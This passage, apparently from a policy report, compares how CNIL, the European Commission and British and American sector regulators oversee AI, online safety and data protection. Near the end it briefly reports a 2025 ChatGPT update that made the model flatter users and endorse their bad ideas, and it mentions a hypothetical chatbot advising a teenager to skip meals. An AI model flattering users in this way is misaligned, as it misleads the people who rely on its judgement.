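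Later judgments dealt with how an authority fits into the rest of government. In 2012 the court ruled against Austria because its data protection authority's office was part of the Federal Chancellery, which supplied the office's staff and supervised the official who ran it. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary for ending its data protection commissioner's six-year term early when it replaced the commissioner with a new agency. The court accepted that Hungary could change its institutions, but held that Hungary had to let the commissioner finish the term.

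These rules leave EU governments free to give a privacy authority more work or to merge it with another body, but they restrict how a merger can happen:

- Ministers may not instruct the merged agency on privacy cases or review its privacy decisions, even just to check that they are lawful.
- A reorganisation may not remove the sitting head of the privacy authority before the term ends.
- A ministry may not supply staff who still answer to the ministry.
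- The agency needs enough money for its privacy work and a separate public budget.

A merged regulator's independence is most at risk when its other mandate gives politicians a say in its work. British ministers, for instance, set priorities for Ofcom's online safety work. If an EU country gave ministers the same power over a merged agency, their priorities could not extend to privacy, which would be awkward when one board decides both the safety and privacy questions raised by an age check. Independence also matters outside Europe, because the European Commission considers it when deciding whether personal data can flow freely to a country such as Canada.

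The case law protects regulators from government orders better than from neglect. Article 52 requires adequate resources without saying how much is adequate, so a government that may not instruct CNIL can still weaken it by making it responsible for more laws without adding staff.

### How France divided the work

In September 2025 two directorates of the economy ministry, DGCCRF (consumer protection and fraud) and DGE (industrial policy), set out a plan for enforcing the AI Act (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025). The plan named market surveillance authorities, which check that AI systems on sale or in use follow the rules. *EU AI Act Implementation* counts 17 of them. CNIL would oversee 15 kinds of AI use and DGCCRF 14, while Arcom, which regulates broadcasting and online platforms, would oversee seven.

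| Area | Planned authority |
|---|---|
| Hiring and managing workers | CNIL |
| Schools; vocational training | CNIL; DGCCRF |
| Access to essential services | CNIL, with the financial supervisor ACPR for financial institutions |
| Policing and border control | CNIL |
| Courts | The highest courts for systems that judges use; CNIL for the rest |
| Elections | CNIL and Arcom |
| Critical infrastructure | Security officials in the economy and environment ministries |
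| Banned manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people | DGCCRF and Arcom |

CNIL's share of AI oversight is partly the result of EU law. Article 74 of the AI Act requires countries to assign oversight of high-risk AI in policing, border control and justice to their data protection authority or to a body with the same independence. DGCCRF answers to a minister, so it could not have overseen those areas.

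DGCCRF would nevertheless coordinate the authorities day to day and be the single contact point that the Act requires, while DGE would represent France on the European AI Board. ANSSI and PEReN would give all the authorities technical help, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. Sharing engineers should most help the smaller authorities, since most could never hire a team to test models. However, the ministry that would coordinate the work also promotes French AI companies, and coordination can't include telling CNIL how to decide a case.

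Parliament has already divided the DSA tasks in a similar way. A 2024 law made Arcom France's Digital Services Coordinator, put DGCCRF in charge of online marketplaces, and gave CNIL the rules on targeted advertising and the profiling of minors. The law also created a network in which the regulators meet. The think tank Renaissance Numérique argued in *Numérique : l'urgence d'une interrégulation efficace* (2025) that someone needs to steer this kind of cooperation.

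The AI plan moved through Parliament much more slowly. The government put it in a bill that adapts French law to many EU rules, and the upper house adopted that bill on 18 February (Sénat, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*, 2026). The lower house had not voted on it by April, according to Hogan Lovells' *Actualités Législatives et Réglementaires* (2026), and in May CNIL still described the plan as before Parliament. On 25 November the government presented another EU adaptation bill, listed in Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*. Its title mentions areas such as consumer protection, health and work, but not AI.

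CNIL already holds one role under the AI Act. According to Bird & Bird's *Is there a specific enacted legislation regulating AI in your jurisdiction?*, France has named CNIL, DGCCRF and the Défenseur des droits, the national rights ombudsman, as authorities that protect fundamental rights. They can request the documents that a company must keep about a high-risk system and report concerns, but a market surveillance authority is responsible for punishing the company under the Act.

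The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and the EU's deadline for naming those authorities was that August. For at least 15 months, the bans applied in France but Parliament had not approved any market surveillance authority to punish violations. The delay matters less for high-risk systems, because the July 2026 amendments postponed most of the duties on them, including those for hiring software, to December 2027.

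### Why CNIL did not get the lead

In a 2022 study of AI in public services, the Conseil d'État, which advises the government as well as judging cases, recommended making CNIL the national authority for the AI Act. It saw close links between regulating AI and regulating data, since most of the sensitive systems involve both. But it called for a deep transformation of CNIL, with more staff and technical skill, so that CNIL would take innovation and better public services as seriously as protecting rights. In July 2024 the EDPB argued more narrowly that data protection authorities should supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration and justice, and recommended that governments consider them for other sensitive uses.

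CNIL makes a similar case in its annual report, where Thomas Dautieu, its director of legal support, argues that putting most high-risk AI under CNIL would mean the GDPR and the AI Act are applied consistently. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants has to satisfy both laws, and a single authority would at least not give it contradictory answers.

The government chose a plan that keeps companies under the authority that already inspects them. A toy manufacturer that adds a voice assistant to a doll would still deal with product safety inspectors, who know toys and have long experience of taking unsafe goods off the market. CNIL has little such experience. Denis acknowledges that market surveillance differs from CNIL's usual work, and CNIL has set up a working group to learn from authorities that already do it.

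Politics probably played a part too. In March 2024 a government-appointed AI commission proposed adding an innovation objective to CNIL's mandate and dropping some of the prior approvals it requires for health data research. Its members included Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Their complaint had some basis, because slow approvals can delay useful medical research. But Mensch and LeCun were also proposing changes to a body that regulates their own companies, which is the type of pressure the independence rules are meant to guard against.

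The government's plan gives CNIL a far larger role than those critics might have wanted, but a smaller one than the Conseil d'État proposed. With six AI specialists, CNIL would have struggled to lead 16 other authorities. This objection would no longer hold if Parliament paid for more staff.

### Advising developers and punishing them

Companies may hide problems from a regulator that advises them because it could later fine them, and the regulator may hesitate to condemn a system that it helped to design. CNIL's main protection against these risks is a separate sanctions committee of six members, whose chair can't be CNIL's president. The president decides whether to open a case, and the committee hears the company and decides on the penalty. Simple cases can go to one member, who can fine up to €20,000.

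The separation is incomplete, because committee members also belong to the full commission of 18 that adopts CNIL's recommendations. A developer that followed the recommendations can expect the committee to respect them. But a developer that thinks they misread the GDPR, or a campaign group that thinks they are too lenient, would be arguing before some of the people who approved them.

The Conseil d'État, which provides the outside check, upheld CNIL's decisions in 97.5% of its 80 rulings in 2025. That figure is less impressive given that only 11 of the 89 appeals CNIL learned of that year concerned sanctions, while 53 came from people who objected when it closed their complaints.

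CNIL advised France Travail in the sandbox during 2024, then fined it €5 million in January 2026 over poor security that had exposed the data of tens of millions of people. Having advised the agency evidently did not stop CNIL from penalising it. However, the fine concerned a different system, so CNIL has yet to show that it would punish a flaw in something it had reviewed itself.

Mistral would be a harder test of CNIL's independence. Most large AI developers have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads on their cases, but Mistral is based in Paris, so CNIL leads on its cases. CNIL could face pressure to go easy on a company that ministers regard as a national champion. The rule against instructions would help, but it doesn't prevent the sympathy that can develop over years of friendly consultation.

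Civil liberties groups think CNIL is already too accommodating. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, has accused it of complicity in big technology companies' avoidance of the GDPR and of leniency towards police use of video analysis software. The Austrian group noyb, whose complaint led to the Google fine, argues more generally that companies should need people's consent to train AI on their personal data. If noyb is right, CNIL's guidance on legitimate interest helps developers break the law.

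CNIL replies that clear rules, which it tests in public consultation, help developers respect people's rights from the start. Its legal position gained some support in May 2025, when a German appeal court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts, accepting at a preliminary stage that legitimate interest could cover it. The practical objection is stronger, since the right to object is of little use to people who don't know that a company has collected their posts. CNIL has published instructions for opting out of training by the main chatbots, but these help only people who use those services and find the page.

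### Harms that involve no personal data

CNIL could act in the Nice case because the cameras filmed people and their cars. If the city had detected parked cars with simple sensors in the road, CNIL would probably have had no grounds to object, however badly the system worked. An authority whose powers depend on personal data being involved will miss some harms, and the AI Act roles would only partly fix this.

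Copyright is one example. In March 2024 France's competition authority fined Google €250 million, partly because the company had used news publishers' articles to train its chatbot Bard, now Gemini, without telling them. This harmed the publishers' bargaining position, which privacy law does little to protect. Healthcare is another example, since a diagnostic model might protect patients' records perfectly and still miss tumours. CNIL wrote its guide *IA en contexte de soins* with HAS, the national health authority, which was a sensible partner because it knows how to judge the quality of care.

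French authorities would also split responsibility for the companion chatbot from the start of this report. CNIL could examine the stored conversations and any use of them for training. If the chatbot exploited the teenager's vulnerability in a way that the AI Act bans, the case would go to DGCCRF and Arcom. CNIL's fundamental rights role would not let it punish the company for the chatbot's advice to skip meals.

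CNIL would see many of the problems with high-risk AI, because software that ranks job applicants, grades pupils or helps the police almost always processes personal data. Discrimination is the best example, as an investigator who asks what data a hiring system used will often find out why it rejects women. CNIL has much less experience with problems such as general-purpose AI models that help people write malicious software, which would be a matter for the European Commission. INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, has brought together ANSSI, Inria, PEReN and the national testing laboratory since early 2025 to study the risks of advanced AI, but it has no power to regulate.

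## The European Commission: online safety and AI enforcement in one institution

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It already enforced the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest platforms and search engines, so it now holds two of the three mandates. Unlike Ofcom, eSafety and CNIL, it is also the EU's executive, which proposes laws, negotiates trade agreements and runs programmes to promote European AI. Any judgement of how well it combines online safety with AI oversight has to allow for the politics of those other roles.

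### Who enforces what

| Subject | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The Commission |
| Smaller platforms | The Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the company is based |
| General-purpose AI models | The AI Office, which is part of the Commission |
| AI systems, such as chatbots and hiring software | The AI Office for some, national market surveillance authorities for the rest |
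| AI systems that EU institutions use | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Personal data | National data protection authorities; the EDPB settles disputes between them |

The Commission cannot fine companies under the GDPR, but it proposes changes to the law. One such proposal, separate from the AI amendments of July 2026, was still going through parliamentary committees in November, according to a MediaLaws tracker.

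Germany has a similar combination at national level. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency that regulates telecoms, post, energy and railways, became the country's Digital Services Coordinator in 2024. The government then chose it as the main market surveillance authority for the AI Act, whereas France planned to divide that work among 17 bodies. A federal commissioner and state authorities still oversee privacy, so a Berlin start-up with a companion chatbot would answer to the Bundesnetzagentur for the AI system and to Berlin's privacy commissioner for the stored conversations. Adding privacy to the agency's remit would be difficult because the GDPR requires privacy regulators to be independent, and ministers oversee much of the agency's other work.

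### What the AI omnibus moved to the AI Office

The July amendments to the AI Act, known as the AI omnibus, took supervision of many chatbots away from national authorities. The original Act already let the AI Office supervise a system if the same company had made both the system and its underlying model. The final text of the amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes the AI Office the only supervisor of two groups of systems.

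One group is AI systems built on a model made by the same company or corporate group, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app. National authorities remain responsible for the exceptions, which are AI in products such as toys and medical devices, AI in critical infrastructure, systems for the courts, and certain systems that banks, police forces and border agencies provide.

The other group covers AI that is part of a very large platform or search engine, whoever made the model. Snapchat's My AI chatbot, for instance, is built on other companies' models, but the AI Office supervises it because Snapchat is a very large platform. The list of exceptions does not apply to this group.

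The AI Office's exclusive power covers the company that provides the system but not its customers. If an employer uses ChatGPT to rank job applicants, a national authority supervises the employer. If a national authority suspects OpenAI itself of a breach, it has to send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must reply within four months, and it can decline to act if it gives reasons.

For these systems, the AI Office can order access to the software, inspect and seal offices, and make a company's promises binding. A company that refuses to cooperate faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

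The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. A general image generator breaks the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban gives the AI Office a direct rule for a problem that the Commission first approached through the DSA, when it opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

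The omnibus largely prevents investigators at the Commission from using the same documents to enforce both the DSA and the AI Act. The AI Office may use information it collects about these systems only to enforce the AI Act. A recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, adds that officials may use evidence from one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the Commission's DSA staff obtained internal tests showing that a chatbot encourages disordered eating, the AI Office would normally have to request the tests again under its own powers.

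The restriction protects companies that answer a narrow question from facing a much wider case, but it also removes one of the main benefits of a merger. DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion, so the two teams can share judgement more easily than files, but even that seems to be hard. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that the AI Office and the platform teams have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes, but gives no details. Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, and Maria Koomen, a technology policy analyst, both want to take enforcement away from the Commission.

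### What one chatbot provider now faces

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reported that it was the first AI chatbot to come under these DSA rules. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, counts 28 designated services and gives January 2027 as the compliance deadline for the newest three. OpenAI will have four sets of obligations from that date.

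| What the supervisor examines | Law | Supervisor | Highest fine, as a share of worldwide turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data and, for the most advanced models, severe risks | AI Act | AI Office | 3% |
| ChatGPT as an AI system: banned practices and transparency to users | AI Act | AI Office | 7% for banned practices, 3% for most other breaches |
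| ChatGPT as a search engine: risks to users, including children, and independent audits | DSA | The Commission's DSA staff | 6% |
| Conversations, and personal data in training | GDPR | Ireland's data protection authority, in the lead | 4% |

Three of the four rows belong to the Commission, and the law requires the authorities to take each other's fines for the same conduct into account. But the procedures remain separate, each with its own evidence. The Commission's power over AI models also has a different legal basis from its power over AI systems. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), its powers over models include requiring documents, obtaining access to a model for testing and ordering a developer to reduce a risk.

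If a 14-year-old confided in ChatGPT and it advised skipping meals, the Commission's DSA staff could ask whether OpenAI had identified this risk to children and done enough about it. OpenAI might reply that a search engine's duties stop when the chatbot answers without searching, as they do under the British Act. The AI Act would probably help no more than it does with other companion chatbots, because its ban on exploiting a child's age sets a demanding test of harm. The DSA is the most promising law for this complaint, though it applies only because ChatGPT is so popular.

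Developers of the most advanced models have had to comply since August 2025, a year before the Commission could penalise them. They must tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. According to the Commission, the AI Office used that year to receive information and hold technical discussions with providers. This early contact should build expertise, but it carries the same risk of capture as CNIL's consultations with developers. The AI Office's first formal cases will help show whether capture has occurred.

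The AI Office also needs more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission's two mandates are also funded differently. Under the DSA, it charges the largest services a yearly fee capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income, so a loss-making company owes nothing. The AI Act has no such fee for model developers, so AI oversight has to compete for a share of the general EU budget.

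### What the count of 315 bodies measures

Zenner and Koomen count 171 EU digital laws, under which 315 bodies hold 597 mandates. The main published basis for their count is the list in *A Dataset of EU Legal and Policy Instruments for the Digital World* (Zenner, Marcus and Sekut, 2025), issued by the Brussels think tank CEPS. The mandate totals come from further research by Zenner and Marcus that CEPS has not yet published.

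The dataset sorts laws into 12 areas, from research funding to finance, and marks enacted laws, pending proposals and planned initiatives separately. Its definition of digital is broad enough to include rules on toys and VAT. The list of bodies covers any EU-level organisation that helps to implement or enforce one of the laws, including advisory bodies, networks of national authorities and the European standards organisations. It leaves out national regulators, and expert groups that only help the Commission to draft detailed rules.

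Most of the 315 bodies are not regulators. The Commission holds about 200 mandates, roughly a third of the total, but only 18 are enforcement mandates, and these cover 12 laws. The other 314 bodies share about 400 mandates, slightly more than one each, so a typical body probably deals with a single law. *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer*, the shorter version of Zenner and Koomen's (2026) argument, describes the laws as "enforced by 315 different bodies", but their own figures do not support this.

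The count does show how much coordination the EU's rules require. Zenner and Koomen's example of TikTok's recommendation system, which must satisfy four laws at once, is more useful for judging how regulators should be arranged. Such overlap need not mean contradiction, however. CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026) finds that requirements a company cannot meet at the same time tend to be rare. CERRE is a think tank whose members include some large technology companies, so it has no obvious reason to play down the burden on them.

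### Has trade pressure changed enforcement?

Zenner and Koomen argue that the Commission cannot enforce the law impartially against American companies while it negotiates with Washington over tariffs and security. The clearest cases come from competition law and from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the most powerful platforms treat their competitors and business users. The Commission enforces these laws too, so its decisions under them are a fair guide to how it might treat AI developers.

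In 2025 the Commission delayed DMA decisions against Apple and Meta after American tariff threats. That April it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, far below the legal maximum of 10% of turnover. Later that year, the media reported that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had lobbied to delay a competition penalty against Google for fear of upsetting a trade truce, as Bertuzzi recalls in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion that September.

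The most serious allegation is that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, ordered officials early in 2026 to delay a fine over Google Search that they had already prepared. More than 30 civil society groups protested. Euronews, which published Bertuzzi's article, has also reported that the Commission fined Google €890 million despite the prospect of new American tariffs.

The Commission issued the first DSA fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million two years after opening the case. Zenner and Koomen consider the fine too small to affect a company with such a wealthy owner. But the Commission imposed it while American politicians were calling the DSA a censorship law.

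These cases show that trade concerns probably affect the timing of decisions, and perhaps the size of fines, but they do not show that pressure has saved any company from a penalty. However, Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) points out that a case officials quietly dropped would leave no public record. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, supports an independent agency but accepts that there is no evidence yet that the Commission has enforced any of these laws incorrectly.

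The evidence is stronger for law-making. In 2021 the Commission suspended work on an EU digital levy under American pressure. In 2024 it removed sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services, after the United States threatened to shut European companies out of its government contracts. Bruegel also worries about the opposite pressure, that the Commission might try to help European companies by punishing their foreign competitors too harshly.

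AI enforcement is too new for a similar test. Most leading developers of general-purpose models are American, so the same pressure is likely. A Commission official said that the AI Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Dialogue can fix a fault faster than a fine, but outsiders cannot easily tell a good settlement from a concession. For AI systems, the law requires the AI Office to publish binding commitments and findings of non-compliance, which is a useful check if the office takes formal decisions.

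The Commission also promotes the industry it supervises. *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that the Commission published three strategies to spread the use of AI while pursuing AI-friendly changes to the rules. The AI omnibus illustrates the conflict between these roles. When some rules proved hard to apply on time, the Commission could ask legislators to postpone them because it also proposes laws. The omnibus proposal also enlarged the Commission's own powers. Democratic accountability is weak too, since the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission but cannot remove one commissioner over one case.

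### Proposals for an independent agency

Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the DSA alone, and illustrates the case for it with a simple game. With invented numbers, the EU gains 10 from enforcement and the United States loses 5, while in a trade war the EU loses 20 and the United States 15. If Washington weighs only its own losses, a tariff leaves it worse off whatever the EU does, so the EU can safely enforce. If Washington commits to retaliating regardless of its losses, enforcing leaves the EU at minus 10 and backing down leaves it at zero, so the EU backs down. If an independent agency decides, the Commission can no longer back down, and Washington would lose 15 from a tariff without changing the decision.

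The argument works only if Washington believes that the Commission has no influence over the agency. In January 2026 the State Department threatened Britain with retaliation over Ofcom's investigation into X, although ministers cannot direct Ofcom's cases. Bruegel regards that threat as empty. An agency would protect individual cases from such pressure, but Washington could still aim its demands at the law itself, as it did with the digital levy and the cloud scheme, because the Commission would still propose the laws.

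Bruegel leaves the AI Act out because its rules are still changing, and legislators benefit when enforcement staff help to write them. It leaves the DMA out because that law is closely tied to the Commission's competition work. Zenner and Koomen want to go further, in three steps:

1. From 2027, a forum modelled on Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum would bring together the EU bodies for data, platforms, AI, cybersecurity and other digital subjects. The Commission would chair it without a vote.
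2. In the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget period, an existing agency that manages health and digital funding would become a Digital Enforcement Agency with 450 to 500 staff. It would investigate and fine companies under the DSA, the DMA and the AI Act, while the Commission would still decide which companies those rules cover.
3. In the long run, a change to the EU treaties would allow fully independent enforcers across digital regulation.

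The agency in the second step would also take over some cross-border GDPR cases, which would make it the closest the EU has to a single regulator with all three mandates. It could do so only after the Commission had formally found that national enforcement had broken down. The Commission, a political body, would then be judging whether an independent data protection authority had failed, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's independence rule.

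The main legal obstacle to moving enforcement to a separate agency is the Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 court ruling that EU institutions may not hand wide policy discretion to outside bodies. In 2014 the Court of Justice allowed an agency some discretion where the law sets precise conditions and courts can review the results. The EU's anti-money-laundering authority, founded in 2024, can fine banks directly. Checking whether a company filed a document would easily fit these limits, but deciding whether a platform has done enough about risks to children's mental health requires much more open judgement, and companies would probably challenge an agency's power to do it.

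Independence may also achieve less than its supporters hope. The GDPR already guarantees it to national authorities, but in 2024 the German, Spanish and Italian authorities issued 416, 281 and 140 fines, while a dozen countries issued fewer than ten each. Zenner and Koomen are especially critical of Ireland, which supervises most of the large American platforms and in 2025 chose a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner. They also say Ireland closes 99.93% of complaints without a decision, though that figure dates from 2021. Ireland did fine Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but only after the EDPB overruled its plan to impose no fine. This suggests that a second body's power to overrule a slow regulator can matter as much as the regulator's independence.

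Staffing would be another problem. Zenner and Koomen expect about 350 of the agency's staff to come from the Commission, but that number is based on planned posts, not current ones. They assign 140 staff to models and data processing together, fewer than Pour Demain recommended for models alone. Bruegel estimates that even a DSA agency would take three to four years to set up.

A new enforcer would take powers from the Commission and some national regulators, and governments that want a smaller EU budget would resist paying for it. Still, the AI Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs a separate agency, to which the Commission would lose powers.

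## Sector regulators: AI overseen by existing agencies

Britain and the United States have no general AI law like the EU's. The medical device regulator oversees hospitals' diagnostic software, and the agency that regulates lenders oversees their credit models. The argument for this approach is that the danger of AI depends on its use. An error rate of one in ten is a minor nuisance in film recommendations but can kill people in cancer tests, and the officials who know how much error is acceptable in a cancer test already work for a health regulator.

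The British government chose this approach in its March 2023 white paper, which set out five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge a decision. Ministers told existing regulators to apply the principles using the powers they already had. They did not put the principles into statute or create an AI regulator. MPs on the Commons science committee reviewed the principles in *Governance of AI* (2024).

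The United States reached much the same arrangement without planning to. Congress has passed no general AI statute, and in April 2023 four federal bodies that enforce consumer, credit, employment and civil rights law said that their existing powers covered automated systems. President Biden issued an executive order that October giving agencies extra AI tasks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the agencies' statutes did not change.

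### An eye test before the FDA

Diabetes can damage the retina, often before the patient notices anything, and cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye and decides whether a patient needs to see a specialist. It was the first device of its kind to make that decision without a doctor interpreting the image.

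The manufacturer had to show that the software worked on ordinary patients. It ran a trial with 900 people at ten primary care sites and compared the software's answers with experts' readings of more detailed images. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had disease serious enough to refer. The software caught 173 of them (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). Both results beat the targets set before the trial, which were to catch 85% of patients who needed referral and clear 82.5% of those who didn't.

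A specialist in medical tests would then ask which patients the software will be used on. About a quarter of the trial's patients had the disease, and 73% of the software's referrals were correct. In a clinic where only 5% of patients have it, the same software would find about 44 of the 50 cases among 1,000 people but would also refer about 100 healthy patients, so only about 30% of its referrals would be correct. FDA reviewers deal with this problem all the time, and they know that a missed case can lead to blindness while a needless referral takes up an afternoon. A general digital regulator would have to learn how to weigh the two.

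The FDA has adapted its rules to software that changes after sale. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes, including how it will retrain and test the software. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route than IDx-DR did, because their makers only have to show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Windecker and colleagues (2025) found that only about 56% of the public summaries for 903 AI devices reported a study of clinical performance. The FDA may hold more evidence than it publishes, but doctors choosing between products can't see it.

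In Britain, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk medical devices pay private organisations to assess their products. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees these organisations rather than approving most devices itself. It then monitors the devices' safety and can act against dangerous ones. Its AI Airlock, a testing programme like CNIL's sandboxes, lets manufacturers work through problems such as how to detect declining accuracy after sale. In September 2025 the MHRA also set up a commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

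### A loan before the FCA

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over conduct supervision when Britain split its single financial regulator, has declined to write special rules for AI. It relies on general rules, especially the Consumer Duty of 2023, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Many firms must also name senior managers who are personally accountable for each area of the business, including when that area uses algorithms.

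Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 97% chance of repaying a loan. She earns £1,800 a month after tax and spends £1,650 on rent, food and bills, and the repayments would be £220. The model may be right, because people in her position often skip meals or borrow elsewhere to avoid a default. But the FCA's rules separate the lender's risk of losing money from the borrower's ability to afford the loan. The repayments would leave her £70 short every month, so the lender should probably refuse. Testing only the accuracy of the model's predictions would not reveal this problem.

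The FCA would also want to know why the model rejected other applicants, whether it treated some groups unfairly and whether the lender could explain a refusal to a customer. Some of these questions overlap with equality and privacy law, which other regulators enforce. The FCA's particular expertise is recognising bad loans, including those that borrowers repay.

Regulating trading takes a different kind of knowledge. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, and the rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled. In 2024 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The algorithm had worked as instructed, and the regulators faulted the controls around it, including a warning that the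 trader could dismiss without reading it in full. The same controls would matter if an AI system had placed the order.

In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a wait-and-see approach to AI that exposed consumers to serious harm. It asked the FCA to give practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and called for stress tests of how the financial system would cope with an AI-driven shock. The FCA can use its general rules against a bad lending model, but firms may not know in advance what the regulator will accept.

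### Plans, money and staff

In early 2024 ministers asked the main British regulators to publish their plans for AI. The FCA, the MHRA, Ofcom and others did so that spring, mostly by matching their existing powers to the five principles. *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that regulators also assured the science committee that they were well placed to handle AI in their sectors. Regulators have an obvious reason to give that answer. The committee welcomed a separate government review of whether regulators needed new powers.

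The committee nonetheless called the sector approach right, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its main worry was funding. The government had offered £10 million to strengthen AI skills across all the regulators, which the MPs thought clearly insufficient compared with the revenues of leading AI developers. A Lords committee had asked that same year for stronger investigation and sanction powers for some regulators, according to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* by the trade association techUK.

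Two years later, the complaint was still a lack of money. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) covers a February hearing of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights and reports that at least 13 British regulators have some AI remit, but none is dedicated to it. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law in every sector, stressed the lack of resources. The commission's whole budget has been about £17 million a year for some time, less than a quarter of what Ofcom budgeted for online safety alone.

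Computer Weekly reports that the regulators at the hearing preferred a coordinating body to a single super-regulator, arguing that sector specialists understand their own fields best. That view is reasonable, though agencies also tend to resist giving up part of their remit.

American agencies have larger budgets, but these can fall quickly. In 2025 the US health department announced 3,500 job cuts at the FDA. It said drug and device reviewers would keep their jobs, but they depend on colleagues who write policy and run computer systems.

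### When closeness becomes capture

A sector regulator usually hires from its industry, deals with the same companies for decades and may depend on their fees for funding. Fees from drug companies pay for about two thirds of the FDA's work on human medicines. According to the theories described earlier, these conditions make capture more likely, and there are documented cases of it.

The case most relevant to AI concerned automated software. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX airliner on its behalf. The aircraft had a system that could push its nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made this system more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated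 too much, and that some Boeing staff acting for the agency had failed to pass on important information.

In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, although none of its 11 outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed it worked. Two House committees reported in 2022 that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen, had prepared the advisers' briefing document jointly with the company, and had kept poor records of their many contacts with it.

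Regulators reply that they can't do this work without close contact with the companies they oversee. If the maker of the eye test had compared its software with the wrong standard, the trial would have been useless, and talking to the FDA beforehand made that mistake less likely. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. Congress accepted some of this argument after the crashes. Its 2020 law let the FAA keep delegating work but tightened the agency's control over the company employees who act on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems that move the flight controls.

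The reply justifies advice and technical meetings, but not leaving meetings out of the record or letting the same people advise a company and then judge its product. CNIL's separate sanctions committee is one way to divide those roles. A digital regulator would need the same safeguards, and perhaps stronger ones, because it would deal mostly with a few very large companies.

### A model that belongs to no sector

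| Use of the same general-purpose model | Who answers for it | British regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies to borrowers in difficulty | The lender | FCA |
| Diagnosing skin conditions in a medical app | The app's maker | MHRA |
| Ranking job applicants | The employer | Equality and Human Rights Commission; Information Commission |
| Talking about health, money and loneliness in a general chatbot | The chatbot's provider | No sector regulator |

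The last row covers the most use. A general chatbot, like a companion marketed as a friend, can stay outside medical device law if its maker says it is not for diagnosis, even though people ask it about their symptoms.

In the first three rows, the middle column includes the developer only if it also sells the finished product. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made the model behind ChatGPT so flattering that it endorsed some users' bad ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. If a similar fault had spread through products built on the same model, a lender's assistant might have reassured borrowers who needed debt advice, and a medical app might have agreed with patients' mistaken guesses. The FCA and the MHRA would each have seen a few odd complaints about a firm that had changed nothing itself, and neither would have had a clear power to ask the developer what it had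 changed.

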